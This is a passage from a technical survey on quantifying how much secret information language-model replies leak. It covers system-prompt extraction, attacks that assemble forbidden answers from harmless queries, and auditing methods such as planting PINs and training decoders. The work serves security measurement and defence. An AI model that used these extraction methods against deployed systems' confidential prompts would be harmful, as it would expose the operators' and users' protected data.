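*Bits Leaked per Query* also reports an experiment, which has to be judged separately from the proof. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to extract a system prompt, get a harmful response, or recover text that the model had been trained to forget. An attack on a system prompt or forgotten text succeeded if its output overlapped closely enough with the original. The researchers used a moderation classifier to determine whether an attack had produced a harmful response. They stopped each attack after 2,000 queries.

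They compared four levels of disclosure: the answer alone, the answer with token probabilities, the answer with the model's reasoning, and all three together. At each level they estimated the mutual information between what the attacker saw and a flag recording whether the attack succeeded. They trained neural networks to compute three lower bounds on this quantity (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) and kept the largest. A later section discusses the biases of such estimators.

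Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen. The researchers plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 on this plot means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For adaptive attacks, the average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03. For fixed attacks, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

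The paper states that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, but its table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. The discrepancy is small, because the table shows the lowest p-value among each model's tasks, and one result below 0.05 is unsurprising with so many tests.

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, or otherwise restricting the choice of tokens, reduced the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries needed. The slope stayed near −1. The paper calls the increase in attack effort exponential, but a slope of −1 means that the number of queries is only inversely proportional to the leakage.

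It is less clear that the slope confirms a law about secrets. The theorem assumes a target that is fixed before the first query and influences every reply, whereas the target in the experiment is a success flag that the researchers compute from the reply. For harmful responses, the classifier needs only the reply, so the reply determines the flag. The true mutual information between the reply and the flag is then the entropy of the flag, h(p), where p is the chance that a query succeeds.

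That alone would produce a slope near −1. Suppose attempts succeed independently with probability p, so an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. If p is 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 queries and the flag's entropy is 0.011 bits. If p is 3%, the attacker needs 33 queries and the entropy is 0.19 bits. The number of queries falls by a factor of 30 and the "leakage" rises by a factor of 17, which gives a slope of −1.2. This calculation involves no secret and only restates that attacks with a higher success rate succeed sooner.

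The measured slopes are closer to −1 than to −1.2, so the success rate may not fully explain them, although errors in the estimates could account for the difference. The argument is also weaker for hidden texts, because deciding whether an output matches the original requires the original. Comparing each estimate with h(p) would show how much the estimates add to the success rate. It would be better still to measure the information that replies carry about the hidden prompt itself, because the sound version of the bound uses that quantity.

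The flat slopes for fixed attacks are not good evidence for the law either. These attacks ignore the token probabilities even when the model discloses them, according to a footnote in the paper, so disclosure can't reduce the number of queries they need. If the estimated leakage rises with disclosure anyway, the slope flattens whether or not the theorem is true. Fixed strategies that use all the evidence should also need fewer queries when each answer reveals more, according to Naghshvar and Javidi's results.

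In the experiment, attackers who used token probabilities or visible reasoning needed far fewer queries, which is of practical interest regardless of the theory.

### What an adversary gains by adapting

A fixed list that repeats each possible query T times extracts at least as much information about the secret from a memoryless system as any adaptive strategy of T queries. Boreale and Pampaloni's proof works because the order of the answers doesn't affect the posterior. An adaptive strategy can't use any query more than T times, so the list includes every answer the strategy would have collected.

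Adapting can give a large advantage, as the envelopes example showed, but the advantage is tiny in Boreale and Pampaloni's hospital example with noisy ages. One of the best two-query strategies there asks for the age and then the postcode, unless the reported age is 68, in which case it asks for the discharge date. This leaks 2.40 bits, compared with 2.38 bits for always asking for the age and the postcode.

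With the Bellman equation mentioned earlier, Boreale and Pampaloni find the best strategy of a given length by working backwards from the last query. Let V_T(p) be the most that T further queries can leak, on average, to an adversary whose current beliefs are p. Then

V_T(p) = max over q of [ I(S;O | q) + Σ P(o | q) V_{T−1}(p′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible answers o to query q, I(S;O | q) is what the answer leaks under the current beliefs, and p′ is the posterior after the answer. V₀ is zero. With one query left, the best choice is therefore the one that reveals the most immediately, but with two left it may not be.

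Suppose the assistant with the 16 folders is also willing to reveal the first 5 bits of the code. That is the most informative opening query, since asking for the location leaks only 4 bits. With two queries, the calculation gives:

| First query | Leaks now | Best second query adds, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 bits of the code | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Location of the code | 4 | 16 | 20 |
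| Open one folder without asking | 1.34 | 4.69 | 6.02 |

An adversary who always chooses the query with the largest immediate gain ends with 9 bits, less than half of what was available. The earlier XOR example needed two answers that shared a random bit, but here each answer depends only on the secret and the query, so the same problem can arise in a system without memory.

The calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Boreale and Pampaloni put the time for T queries at roughly the number of secrets times (number of answers × number of possible queries)^(T+1). A strategy of only two queries against a four-digit PIN, chosen from 1,000 possible yes-or-no questions, takes 8 × 10¹³ steps. Nobody can list all the prompts a language model accepts, let alone all its replies, so practical attacks have to rely on rules of thumb.

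Naghshvar and Javidi prove that choosing each query based on earlier answers brings no significant gain if one query is the most informative whatever the adversary currently believes. An adversary who wants one bit and has found the wording with the most reliable answer should keep using it. Their paper also cites earlier work which found that, for a secret with two possible values and a fixed number of queries, adapting the queries doesn't make the error probability shrink at a faster exponential rate. Stopping early still helps in both cases.

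Even for a long secret, adapting each query to earlier replies may not improve the main term of the estimate. If the adversary can ask any yes-or-no question, and each reply has the same chance of being wrong, the problem is equivalent to sending a message over a noisy channel. Naghshvar and Javidi note that feedback about what has arrived doesn't raise the capacity of such a channel. A well-chosen fixed list of queries can therefore extract a long secret at nearly the same number of bits per query as adaptive querying, and adapting mainly reduces the number of queries needed at the end to become certain. Adapting matters most when an early answer shows where to look next, as it does for an assistant with access to many files.

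## What mutual information leaves out, and the measures that catch it

A query limit based on a leakage measure protects a secret only as well as that measure captures the risk. Of the two earlier models, one always reveals two digits of a random PIN and the other reveals the whole PIN half the time. Both leak 6.64 bits, but only the second gives an attacker a 50% chance of guessing the PIN in one try. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), used cases like this to argue that an average can hide a serious risk. A leakage figure is useful only if it puts a bound on the harm an attack can do, and entropy can be arbitrarily large even when the attacker's best guess is almost certainly right.

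*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) adds that mutual information gets its practical meaning from sending and compressing messages, which are different problems from guarding a PIN.

### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's remedy was to start from the threat, a correct guess at the first attempt, and define the measure from it. Write V(S) for the guessing probability before the conversation, which is the largest prior probability, and V(S|X) for the guessing probability afterwards. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the transcript raises it:

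log₂ [V(S|X) / V(S)]

Min-entropy leakage is named after min-entropy, log₂ (1/V(S)), which equals ordinary entropy if all candidates are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. For a random PIN, V(S) is 0.0001. The model that reveals two digits raises V(S) to 0.01, a factor of 100, so its min-entropy leakage is 6.64 bits, the same as its mutual information. The model that reveals everything half the time raises V(S) to 0.50005, a factor of about 5,000, so its min-entropy leakage is 12.29 bits, 1 bit short of full disclosure.

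If every secret is equally likely and the secret fully determines the answers, the min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the number of possible answers. Smith gives the example of an election in which the individual votes are secret but the total is public. If six voters each toss a coin to decide their vote, the total can take seven values, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The chance of guessing all six votes rises from 1/64 to 7/64. The mutual information is lower, at 2.33 bits, because some totals are much more likely than others.

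Two systems with the same min-entropy leakage can still pose different threats. Smith compares a program that reveals a whole number one time in eight with one that always narrows it down to eight possibilities. Here is the same comparison for a PIN, with the two-digit model added:

| What the model does | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Success with one guess | Success with two guesses |
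|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals two digits | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits | 1% | 2% |
| Reveals the whole PIN half the time | 6.64 bits | 12.29 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Always narrows the PIN down to two candidates | 12.29 bits | 12.29 bits | 50% | 100% |

The last model is the worst if the adversary has two guesses. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the second model may be worse, because the adversary knows when it has the PIN and can avoid guessing otherwise. Smith accepts that no single number can describe all these situations, but considers the risk of the secret being guessed in one try basic enough to build on.

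### The case for keeping Shannon's measure

A defender of mutual information can reply that it has an exact chain rule and that conversations are long. The first point is strong. Suppose that whenever the second model in the table refuses, the adversary finds a wording that extracts the digits one at a time. This happens in half of the conversations, and each digit extracted is worth 3.32 bits, so each adds 1.66 bits of mutual information. The min-entropy leakage of the whole conversation grows by 0.001 bits with the first digit, 0.013 with the second, 0.12 with the third and 0.86 with the fourth. Those figures correctly describe the success of a single guess, which hardly changes until the end, but a company that monitors conversations wants a warning before the last digit, and the steady rise in mutual information provides one.

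Min-entropy leakage also does little to predict how much a series of questions will reveal, a concern Smith raises about his own measure. By this measure, "Is the PIN 1234?" and "Is the PIN below 5000?" both leak 1 bit about a random four-digit PIN, because each has two possible answers. But a guess at the PIN is correct 0.14% of the time after thirteen questions of the first kind and 82% of the time after thirteen well-chosen questions of the second kind. Mutual information differs after just one question, at 0.0015 bits for the first kind and 1 bit for the second.

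The second half of the reply is weaker because averages are informative about many independent events, and a long conversation about one PIN may contain only one that matters. If the model either cooperates throughout or refuses throughout, the outcomes of forty queries are not independent, so averaging over them does not help.

The problem remains even with many independent secrets. Suppose there are 20 conversations, each with its own random PIN. If the model reveals each PIN half the time, the adversary typically ends up with ten PINs and has one chance in 10⁴⁰ of guessing the other ten, which agrees with the 133 bits of uncertainty that remain on average. But about once in a million attempts the model reveals all 20, and these rare cases account for nearly all of the adversary's successes in getting every PIN right. If the model instead always reveals two digits of each PIN, the chance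 of getting all 20 right is one in 10⁴⁰ every time. Mutual information describes the typical outcome here, while min-entropy leakage reflects the rare one.

Mutual information is therefore the better measure for tracking a leak as it builds up and for counting queries, but deciding whether the result is safe requires the guessing probability.

### Maximal leakage

Min-entropy leakage assumes that the adversary wants S itself. Suppose one of a clinic's 100 patients has a rare condition, and the hidden notes of the clinic's assistant record whether the current patient is that person. The assistant mentions a special diet in 50% of its replies if the patient has the condition and in 5% otherwise. A mention raises the probability of the condition from 1% to 9.2%. The best guess is "no" with or without the reply, so the min-entropy leakage about the condition is exactly zero. A second mention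 in a separate session would raise the probability to 50.3%, which would change the best guess to "yes".

The adversary may instead want to know which patient is using the assistant. Before the reply, any guess is right 1% of the time. After a mention, the adversary guesses the patient with the condition, and otherwise guesses one of the other 99. Averaged over both kinds of reply, the guess is right 1.45% of the time. By min-entropy leakage, the reply leaks nothing about the condition but leaks 0.54 bits about the patient's identity, because it raises the chance of a correct guess by a factor of 1.45.

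Issa and colleagues define maximal leakage to cover every such target. They let the adversary pursue any discrete quantity U that depends on the secret, possibly with some randomness of its own, and that influences the transcript only through the secret. Maximal leakage is the largest value, over all choices of U, of the logarithm of the factor by which the transcript raises the chance of guessing U. This looks impossible to calculate, since there are infinitely many choices, but they prove that it equals

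L(S→X) = log₂ Σₓ maxₛ P(x|s)

where s ranges over all secrets with a positive prior probability. In words, take the highest probability that any secret gives to each transcript, add these up and take the logarithm. For the clinic, the sum is 0.5 for a mention and 0.95 for no mention, which gives 1.45 again. No other target could have gained more from that reply.

The proof that some target always reaches this value works like the clinic example. It splits each likely secret into pieces about as improbable as the least likely secret, so that the adversary gains as much as possible from any answer that favours one secret over the others. A uniform secret needs no splitting, and its maximal leakage equals its min-entropy leakage.

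Maximal leakage is never below mutual information. Mutual information is the average of log₂ [P(x|s)/P(x)] over secrets and transcripts. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

I(S;X) ≤ log₂ Σₓ Σₛ P(s) P(x|s) × P(x|s) / P(x)

Replacing the last P(x|s) with its maximum over all secrets cannot decrease the right-hand side. For each x, the remaining factors then sum to 1 over s, because Σₛ P(s) P(x|s) is P(x). This leaves the formula for maximal leakage.

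Mutual information and maximal leakage agree when a model truthfully names the first digit of a random PIN, which leaks 3.32 bits by both measures. When answers are noisy, maximal leakage is higher. A yes-or-no reply that is wrong 10% of the time has a maximal leakage of log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, against 0.53 bits of mutual information. At a 40% error rate, the figures are 0.26 and 0.029. The ratio grows without limit as the error rate approaches 50%, so no fixed multiple of mutual information is a safe substitute for maximal leakage.

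Issa and colleagues also examined whether the maximum would rise if the adversary had more freedom. They let the adversary choose its target after seeing the answer, count a guess close to the truth as a success, make several guesses, or value some successes more than others. None of these changes raised the maximum.

Maximal leakage has a one-sided chain rule: the leakage of two answers is at most the leakage of the first plus the largest leakage of the second after any possible first answer. This corrects the query limit for the assistant with 16 folders, which allowed 8 bits for two queries that leak 20. Under maximal leakage, asking for the location counts as 4 bits, and opening a folder counts as 16 from the start because it has 65,537 possible results, including "empty". The limit for the pair is then the correct 20 bits. In a memoryless system, the sum of each query's maximal leakage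 is an upper bound on the total leakage, even if the adversary adapts.

Kurri and colleagues apply the same idea to an adversary who can keep guessing. Their measure is the largest factor by which the transcript reduces the expected number of guesses, over all targets the adversary might be trying to guess. Suppose the secret is a fair bit, and the model states it half the time and otherwise refuses. The mutual information is 0.5 bits. The reply raises the chance of a correct first guess by a factor of at most 1.5 and reduces the expected number of guesses by a factor of at most 1.33. Kurri and colleagues found the 1.33 figure for the one-bit case and consider a general formula hard to derive.

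### Guesses with different values

If a company knows what the adversary wants, it can use g-leakage, which replaces the chance of a correct guess with the expected value of the best available action. A gain function g(w, s) specifies what the adversary earns by choosing action w when the secret is s. The action can be a guess at part of the secret, a guess that only has to be close, or a list of three PINs to try. Before the conversation, the best action is worth

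V_g(S) = max over w of Σₛ P(s) g(w, s)

After the conversation, the adversary chooses the best action for each transcript, and V_g(S|X) is the resulting expected gain. The g-leakage is log₂ [V_g(S|X) / V_g(S)]. If the gain is 1 for guessing the exact secret and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

For every prior and every non-negative gain function, including ones nobody thought of, g-leakage is at most the min-entropy capacity, which is the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call this the Miracle Theorem in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014). The uniform prior always reaches this capacity, which is given by the same sum of maxima as maximal leakage.

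The joint probability of a secret and a transcript x is at most the secret's prior probability times maxₛ P(x|s). Each transcript therefore adds at most maxₛ P(x|s) times V_g(S) to the expected gain, whichever action is taken. Summing over transcripts gives the bound.

The ratio in these definitions can mislead. Alvim and colleagues consider a system that holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. For an adversary who wants the whole list, the probability of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is no progress in practice. For an adversary who wants any one password, it rises from about 0.001 to 1. Both probabilities grow by a factor of 1,024, so the leakage is 10 bits in either case. The increase in probability, which they call additive leakage, is negligible for the first adversary and 0.999 for the second.

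A ratio can also exaggerate a small risk. If a model reveals a random 128-bit key once in a million conversations and otherwise gives a fixed refusal, its maximal leakage is 108 bits, while the adversary's chance of success is one in a million. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the key, but describing it as "108 of 128 bits" is misleading. Issa and colleagues prefer the ratio because passwords are already hard to guess. They also show that maximal leakage of L bits limits the absolute increase in guessing probability to 1 − 2^(−L), which is 6.7 percentage points for 0.1 bits.

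Additive leakage also allows for penalties, so it can account for the alarm that min-entropy leakage could not. Suppose the gain function assigns 1 to a correct PIN, −1 to a wrong one, and 0 to not guessing. Against the model that reveals everything half the time, the adversary guesses only when it knows the PIN and gains 0.5 on average. Against the model that always leaves two candidates, a guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the adversary gains 0 on average.

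Mutual information is an additive g-leakage for an adversary that assigns a probability to every candidate secret and earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. It does best by reporting its actual beliefs, which earns −H(S) on average before the conversation and −H(S|X) after it, so the gain is I(S;X). *Tunable measures for information leakage* describes a family of measures with a parameter α. At α = 1, the adversary refines its beliefs and the measure is mutual information; as α goes to infinity, the adversary makes a single best guess and the measure becomes maximal leakage. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) defines a broader class that includes this family.

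### A diagnosis and a comma

Mutual information gives every bit the same weight, however sensitive it is, so a trivial detail can count as a larger leak than a diagnosis. Suppose an assistant has a patient's file, and its replies reveal whether there is a comma after the date. If a comma was as likely as not, the leak is 1 bit. If the replies instead reveal whether the patient has a disease that 1% of patients have, the leak is 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is usually the expected one.

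A limit on total leakage may not protect the most important fact. If the file contains 50,000 bits, a model that leaks 1 bit has withheld 99.998% of it, but that bit could be the diagnosis. The simplest solution is to define S as the diagnosis alone and measure leakage about it. A gain function is better if several facts matter to different degrees.

Scoring leakage by how much of the text an adversary reconstructs can be even worse. Issa and colleagues give an example of a system that tosses a coin to decide whether to publish a secret string of random bits unchanged or with every bit flipped. On average, the adversary gets half the bits wrong, the same as by guessing blindly. But the adversary knows that the secret is one of two strings, and needs at most two attempts to find it.

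### What the adversary can compute

All the measures so far assume an adversary with unlimited computing power. Smith states this assumption explicitly, noting that an output may determine the secret even if the adversary cannot efficiently compute the secret from it.

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so its output can contain nearly all the information about a secret without giving an adversary a practical way to recover it. Suppose an adversary gets an agent to print the 256-bit hash of a random 128-bit key. Two keys almost never share a hash, so the hash determines the key, and the mutual information is almost exactly 128 bits. Min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage are also about 128 bits. But the best known way to find the key is to hash candidates until one matches, which takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸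 attempts on average, or about five billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second.

The hash of a four-digit PIN also leaks the whole secret, 13.29 bits, and in this case the figure reflects the practical risk. An ordinary laptop can hash all 10,000 PINs in well under a second. Even with a deliberately slow hash function that takes one second per attempt, trying every PIN takes less than three hours.

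The chain rule makes the problem worse for anyone who adds up the leakage answer by answer. Once the agent has printed the hash of the long key, no uncertainty about the key remains in Shannon's sense. If the agent then prints the key itself, that second answer adds zero bits, even though it causes the harm.

Cryptographers deal with this by limiting the adversary's computing time. Goldwasser and Micali's definition of semantic security requires that an encrypted message give an adversary with realistic computing time almost no help in guessing any efficiently computable property of the original message. Smith writes that combining this approach with measures of information would be valuable but challenging. Until someone does, a small leakage is reassuring even against an adversary with unlimited computing time, but a large leakage does not prove that anyone can exploit it.

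### What the adversary believed beforehand

Mutual information also depends on the assumed prior. A truthful answer to whether a PIN lies between 1920 and 2019 leaks 0.08 bits if all PINs are equally likely, but 1 bit to the adversary described earlier, who gives that range a 50% probability. A company that assumes PINs are random would underestimate the leak to this adversary by a factor of twelve.

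Alvim and colleagues recommend capacity when the prior is unknown. Maximal leakage works nearly as well and needs no search for the worst prior. It depends on which secrets are possible but not on how likely they are, and is 1 bit in both cases above. It also covers adversaries with information from elsewhere. Issa and colleagues prove that the model's answers leak no more to someone with such information than to someone without it, provided the information is connected to the answers only through the secret.

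The remaining case is an attacker whose beliefs are wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone point out that attackers get much of their information about people from social networks and forums, and that it may be inaccurate, misleading or outdated. They combine min-entropy leakage with the approach of Clarkson and colleagues, who measure how far an attacker's beliefs move towards the truth.

The protected fact may not be in the prompt. The clinic's assistant, for instance, held a note that was only related to the patient's identity. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it, and Cynthia Dwork later showed that no useful database can meet this standard. Mestel calculated the most that a system can leak about any related secret, and the result is the same sum of maxima.

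### Counting only forbidden answers

Sometimes only certain conclusions are dangerous. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, study adversaries who piece together the answer to a forbidden question, for example about chemical weapons, from replies to harmless ones. The secret here is the correct answer a*, which the model knows from its training. Let p be the probability that the adversary gives to a* before the conversation and p′ the probability afterwards. Their measure, impermissible information leakage, is

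IIL = p′ log₂ (p′ / p)

A rise in belief from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so the logarithm of the ratio is the same for both. Multiplying it by the final belief gives 2.85 bits for the first and 0.03 bits for the second.

For a set of forbidden answers, Glukhov and colleagues add up this expression over the set and average over transcripts. Mutual information is calculated the same way, but over all answers, forbidden or not. Suppose a question has four options, equally likely to the adversary, and the replies convince the adversary of a wrong one. The adversary's beliefs have moved by 2 bits, but the IIL is zero because it no longer believes the right answer. Glukhov and colleagues consider this outcome acceptable, but it would count as a failure under a limit on mutual information.

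If the adversary's expectations about the model's replies are accurate, each answer contributes zero or more on average, again by Jensen's inequality. Expected IIL is then at most the mutual information, so a limit on mutual information also limits expected IIL. If the expectations are wrong, IIL can be negative, for example when replies lead the adversary to abandon a correct belief.

Because the IIL weights by the final belief, it gives hardly any warning of an extraction in progress. Suppose the forbidden answer is a random four-digit PIN and the model reveals its digits in order. The IIL of the conversation is 0.003 bits after one digit, 0.07 after two, 1.0 after three and 13.29 after four. The measure does separate the two models at the start of this section, with 0.07 bits for the one that always reveals two digits and 6.64 for the one that reveals everything half the time.

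This also matters when adding up leakage across queries. Glukhov and colleagues show that if no single exchange can leak more than ε, then k exchanges in separate sessions leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between answers. The bound ε has to hold even for the beliefs an adversary may have late in an attack. In the digits example, a digit adds 0.003 bits to the total if it is the first one asked about, but the last digit adds more than 12 bits once the other three are known.

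### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Question it answers | How it adds over queries | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much does the adversary's uncertainty fall on average? | Exactly, by the chain rule | Tracking a leak as it builds up, or estimating how many queries an extraction needs |
| Min-entropy leakage | By what factor does the chance of guessing the secret in one try rise? | Early answers may add almost nothing and the last one nearly everything | The secret is known, its prior is reliable and a single correct guess does the damage |
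| Maximal leakage | By what factor could the chance of guessing anything related to the secret rise? | The total is at most the sum of the per-query values in a memoryless system, even for adaptive queries | The adversary's aim or prior is unknown and a cautious limit is acceptable |
| g-leakage | How much more can the adversary earn from its best action? | No general rule for single-query values, but maximal leakage limits the total if gains are never negative | Some parts of the secret matter more than others, or wrong guesses have a cost (use the additive version) |
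| Expected impermissible information leakage | How much does belief in forbidden answers grow, weighted by the final belief? | At most the sum of per-query limits plus a term for dependence, if the limits cover later beliefs | Only some conclusions are dangerous and misleading the adversary is harmless |

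## Estimating the leakage of a real model

The figures in the previous sections came from tables that gave the probability of each answer for each secret. Nobody has such a table for a deployed language model, so an auditor has to estimate the leakage.

The simplest way to estimate leakage is to put many random PINs in the system prompt, collect the replies and count how often each reply occurs with each PIN. This works for yes-or-no answers but not for free text, which has too many possible replies. Even a request for ten different even numbers below 10,000 has about 10³⁷ possible replies, so nearly every reply in a sample of a million would be unique. Each unique reply would occur with only one PIN, and the counts would suggest that the reply determines the PIN. Even a model that never received the PIN would therefore appear to leak all of it.

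An auditor can shrink the table by recording only a summary of each reply, such as how often each digit appears, but this loses whatever else the reply reveals. Which methods work better depends on how much access the auditor has to the model.

### With the model's weights

An auditor who has the weights can compute the entries of the table directly. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, whose weights are public, in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026). They put a PIN in the model's system prompt, asked for lists of random numbers, and tried to identify the PIN from the lists.

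To score a candidate PIN, they inserted it into the same system prompt and ran the model on a list they had already observed. The model computes the probability of each token in the list, given the prompt and the tokens before it, without generating any new text. The product of these probabilities is P(x|s), the likelihood of the list if the PIN is s. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over all 10,000 candidates.

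Small differences in probability add up. Suppose the numbers in a list are on average 5% more probable under one PIN than under another. A list of ten numbers favours the first PIN by 1.6 to 1, but 20 such lists favour it by about 17,000 to 1.

To estimate the leakage, the auditor repeats this with many randomly chosen PINs and records log₂ of the true PIN's posterior probability divided by its prior for each conversation. If the probability of the true PIN rises from 0.01% to 30%, the recorded value is 11.55 bits. If the probability falls, the value is negative. The average over conversations approaches I(S;X), and the only error is from sampling.

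This requires the auditor to reproduce the conditions under which the model wrote the reply. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the prompt template, or a close approximation to it. With the wrong template, the calculation describes a different channel and can assign high probability to the wrong PIN. An adversary who is unsure of the template can average the likelihoods over several plausible versions. The weights have to match too. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used other models to score Qwen's lists, they identified the PIN much less often.

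Leakage is harder to estimate when a model reasons privately before it answers. The likelihood of the visible answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, and nobody can compute that sum exactly. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided the problem by turning Qwen's reasoning off.

They also divide the log-likelihood of each list by its number of tokens, so that longer lists don't count for more. For a single list this leaves the ranking of the candidates unchanged, and a ranking was all they needed. But it distorts the posterior. If a list of 50 tokens is 1,000 times as likely under one PIN as under another, normalising reduces that ratio to 1.15. Across several lists of different lengths, it can change the ranking as well. A figure in bits therefore requires the plain sum of the log-likelihoods.

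A third difficulty is the amount of computation the search requires. Scoring 10,000 PINs on 20 lists takes 200,000 runs of the model for each secret. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a search that picked out 250 to 320 promising PINs and scored only those on all the lists. In 4 of 50 tests, the true PIN was not among them. An auditor can't give the discarded PINs a probability of zero, because a single miss would then make the measured uncertainty infinite. If the auditor reserved 8% of the probability for them, to match the rate of misses, the measured uncertainty would be about 1.5 bits even if the search identified the PIN with certainty in all the other tests, and all of it would be caused by the incomplete search.

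For a long key or a whole document, scoring every candidate is out of the question. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give two formulas that need only a random sample of alternatives. Both compare the likelihood of the reply under the true secret with an average likelihood:

log₂ [ P(x|s) / average of P(x|s′) ]

The expected result is at most I(S;X) if the average covers the true secret and K − 1 random alternatives, and at least I(S;X) if it covers only the alternatives. For the earlier reply that is right nine times in ten and leaks 0.53 bits, the expected results with one alternative are 0.27 and 1.27 bits. With 100 alternatives, both are within about 0.005 bits of the true value.

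The upper formula is valuable because it is the only method in this section that gives an upper bound on leakage. But it needs exact likelihoods, covers only the queries the auditor tried, and is useless for large leaks. If the model states its key outright, that reply has almost zero probability under every other possible key, so the formula gives an enormous bound.

### With text only

Customers of a closed model see only its text. They can still plant secrets of their own and train a second model, called a decoder, to recover them. Fairoze and colleagues proceeded as follows:

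1. They drew 1,000 random numbers of a given length and put each into a system prompt with an instruction to keep it confidential.
2. They sent ordinary requests and collected ten replies for each combination of number and request.
3. They set aside a tenth of the numbers, with all their replies, for testing and another tenth for adjusting the decoder.
4. They trained a small language model on the rest to take a reply as input and output a probability for each possible digit.
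5. They measured the decoder's cross-entropy on the test set, which is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the decoder gave to the correct value.

They also trained identical decoders on shuffled data, in which the numbers no longer matched the replies. These decoders beat chance by at most two percentage points, so the training procedure wasn't creating the signal.

Cross-entropy can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, H(S|X). To see why, write q(s|x) for the decoder's probabilities and P(s|x) for the correct posterior. For every secret and reply,

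−log₂ q(s|x) = −log₂ P(s|x) + log₂ [ P(s|x) / q(s|x) ]

Now average over the secrets, weighted by the posterior for a given reply. The left side becomes the decoder's cross-entropy for that reply. On the right, the first term becomes H(S | X = x) and the second becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from P, which is never negative. Averaging over replies gives

cross-entropy ≥ H(S|X), and therefore H(S) − cross-entropy ≤ I(S;X).

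Poole and colleagues trace this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). The gap between the bound and the true mutual information equals the average divergence between the decoder's probabilities and the correct ones, so a better decoder gives a tighter bound.

The proof assumes that the decoder has not been fitted to the test replies. On its own training data, a decoder can memorise which PIN goes with which reply, so its cross-entropy can approach zero even for a model that leaks nothing. The same PIN can safely appear in both the training and test sets with different replies, since a real adversary can also practise on every possible PIN.

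### How many secrets to plant

The auditor chose the secrets and therefore knows H(S), which is a large advantage over having only samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that take N samples of two quantities, assume nothing about their distribution, and produce a lower bound on mutual information that holds with 99% confidence. It proves that such a method will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 27 bits for 1,000 samples. Such a method would need about 10⁷⁴ samples to establish a leak of 500 bits from a system prompt.

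Samples can't show how many rare values a distribution has. If 1,000 samples are all different, there may be a million possible values or 10¹⁰⁰. An auditor who draws the secrets from a known distribution avoids this problem and only needs to estimate the cross-entropy, which is an ordinary average.

McAllester and Stratos also give a margin of error for the cross-entropy estimate. If no loss can exceed F bits, the average over N independent tests is within F × √(ln 40 / (2N)) of the true cross-entropy with 95% confidence. Ten replies about the same secret do not count as ten independent tests. For a four-digit PIN, an auditor can cap the losses by mixing 1% of a uniform guess into the decoder's output. Every PIN then has a probability of at least one in a million, so F is 19.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.015 bits to the cross-entropy. The margin is 2.7 bits with 100 test secrets,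 0.86 with 1,000 and 0.27 with 10,000, though the actual error is usually smaller than these worst-case margins.

### Why the decoder's bound can be loose

Fairoze and colleagues add up the cross-entropies of the separate digits. If the decoder predicts each digit from the reply alone, this loosens the bound further. By the chain rule, the uncertainty about a two-digit number is

H(S₁,S₂|X) = H(S₁|X) + H(S₂|S₁,X)

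and the last term is at most H(S₂|X), because knowing the first digit can only reduce the average uncertainty about the second. The sum of the separate uncertainties is therefore too large whenever the reply links the digits. Suppose a reply reveals only the last digit of their sum. It leaks 3.32 bits, because it reduces 100 candidates to ten. Yet each digit on its own remains uniformly distributed, so even a perfect digit-by-digit decoder would measure a leak of zero. The solution is to supply the correct first digit when scoring the second, as Fairoze and colleagues do with some of their decoders.

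A decoder can also identify the right secret while giving it a probability well below 1. Against Claude Opus 4.6, Fairoze and colleagues recovered every two-digit number in the test set, but their lowest cross-entropy was 2.06 bits. A decoder that gives each correct digit a probability of 49%, and every wrong digit less, would produce both results. If the decoder always recovers the number, the model leaks all 6.64 bits, but the cross-entropy establishes only that it leaks at least 4.58.

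In such cases, Fano's inequality gives a better bound, because it uses only the success rate. The 82% recovery rate for four-digit numbers reported earlier implies that at most 3.07 bits of uncertainty remained, so the replies leaked at least 10.2 bits, apart from sampling error.

Decoders can also be overconfident. For GPT-5.4 nano, the cross-entropy for two digits was between 10.65 and 11.52 bits, depending on the confidentiality instruction, whereas a uniform guess would have given 6.64 bits. The resulting lower bound on leakage is below −4 bits, which is uninformative because leakage is never negative.

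### MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE

When H(S) is unknown, for instance because the secrets are real documents, researchers often use a critic, a neural network f(s,x) that scores how well a secret and a transcript match. They train it to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to mismatched pairs, in which the secret comes from a different conversation.

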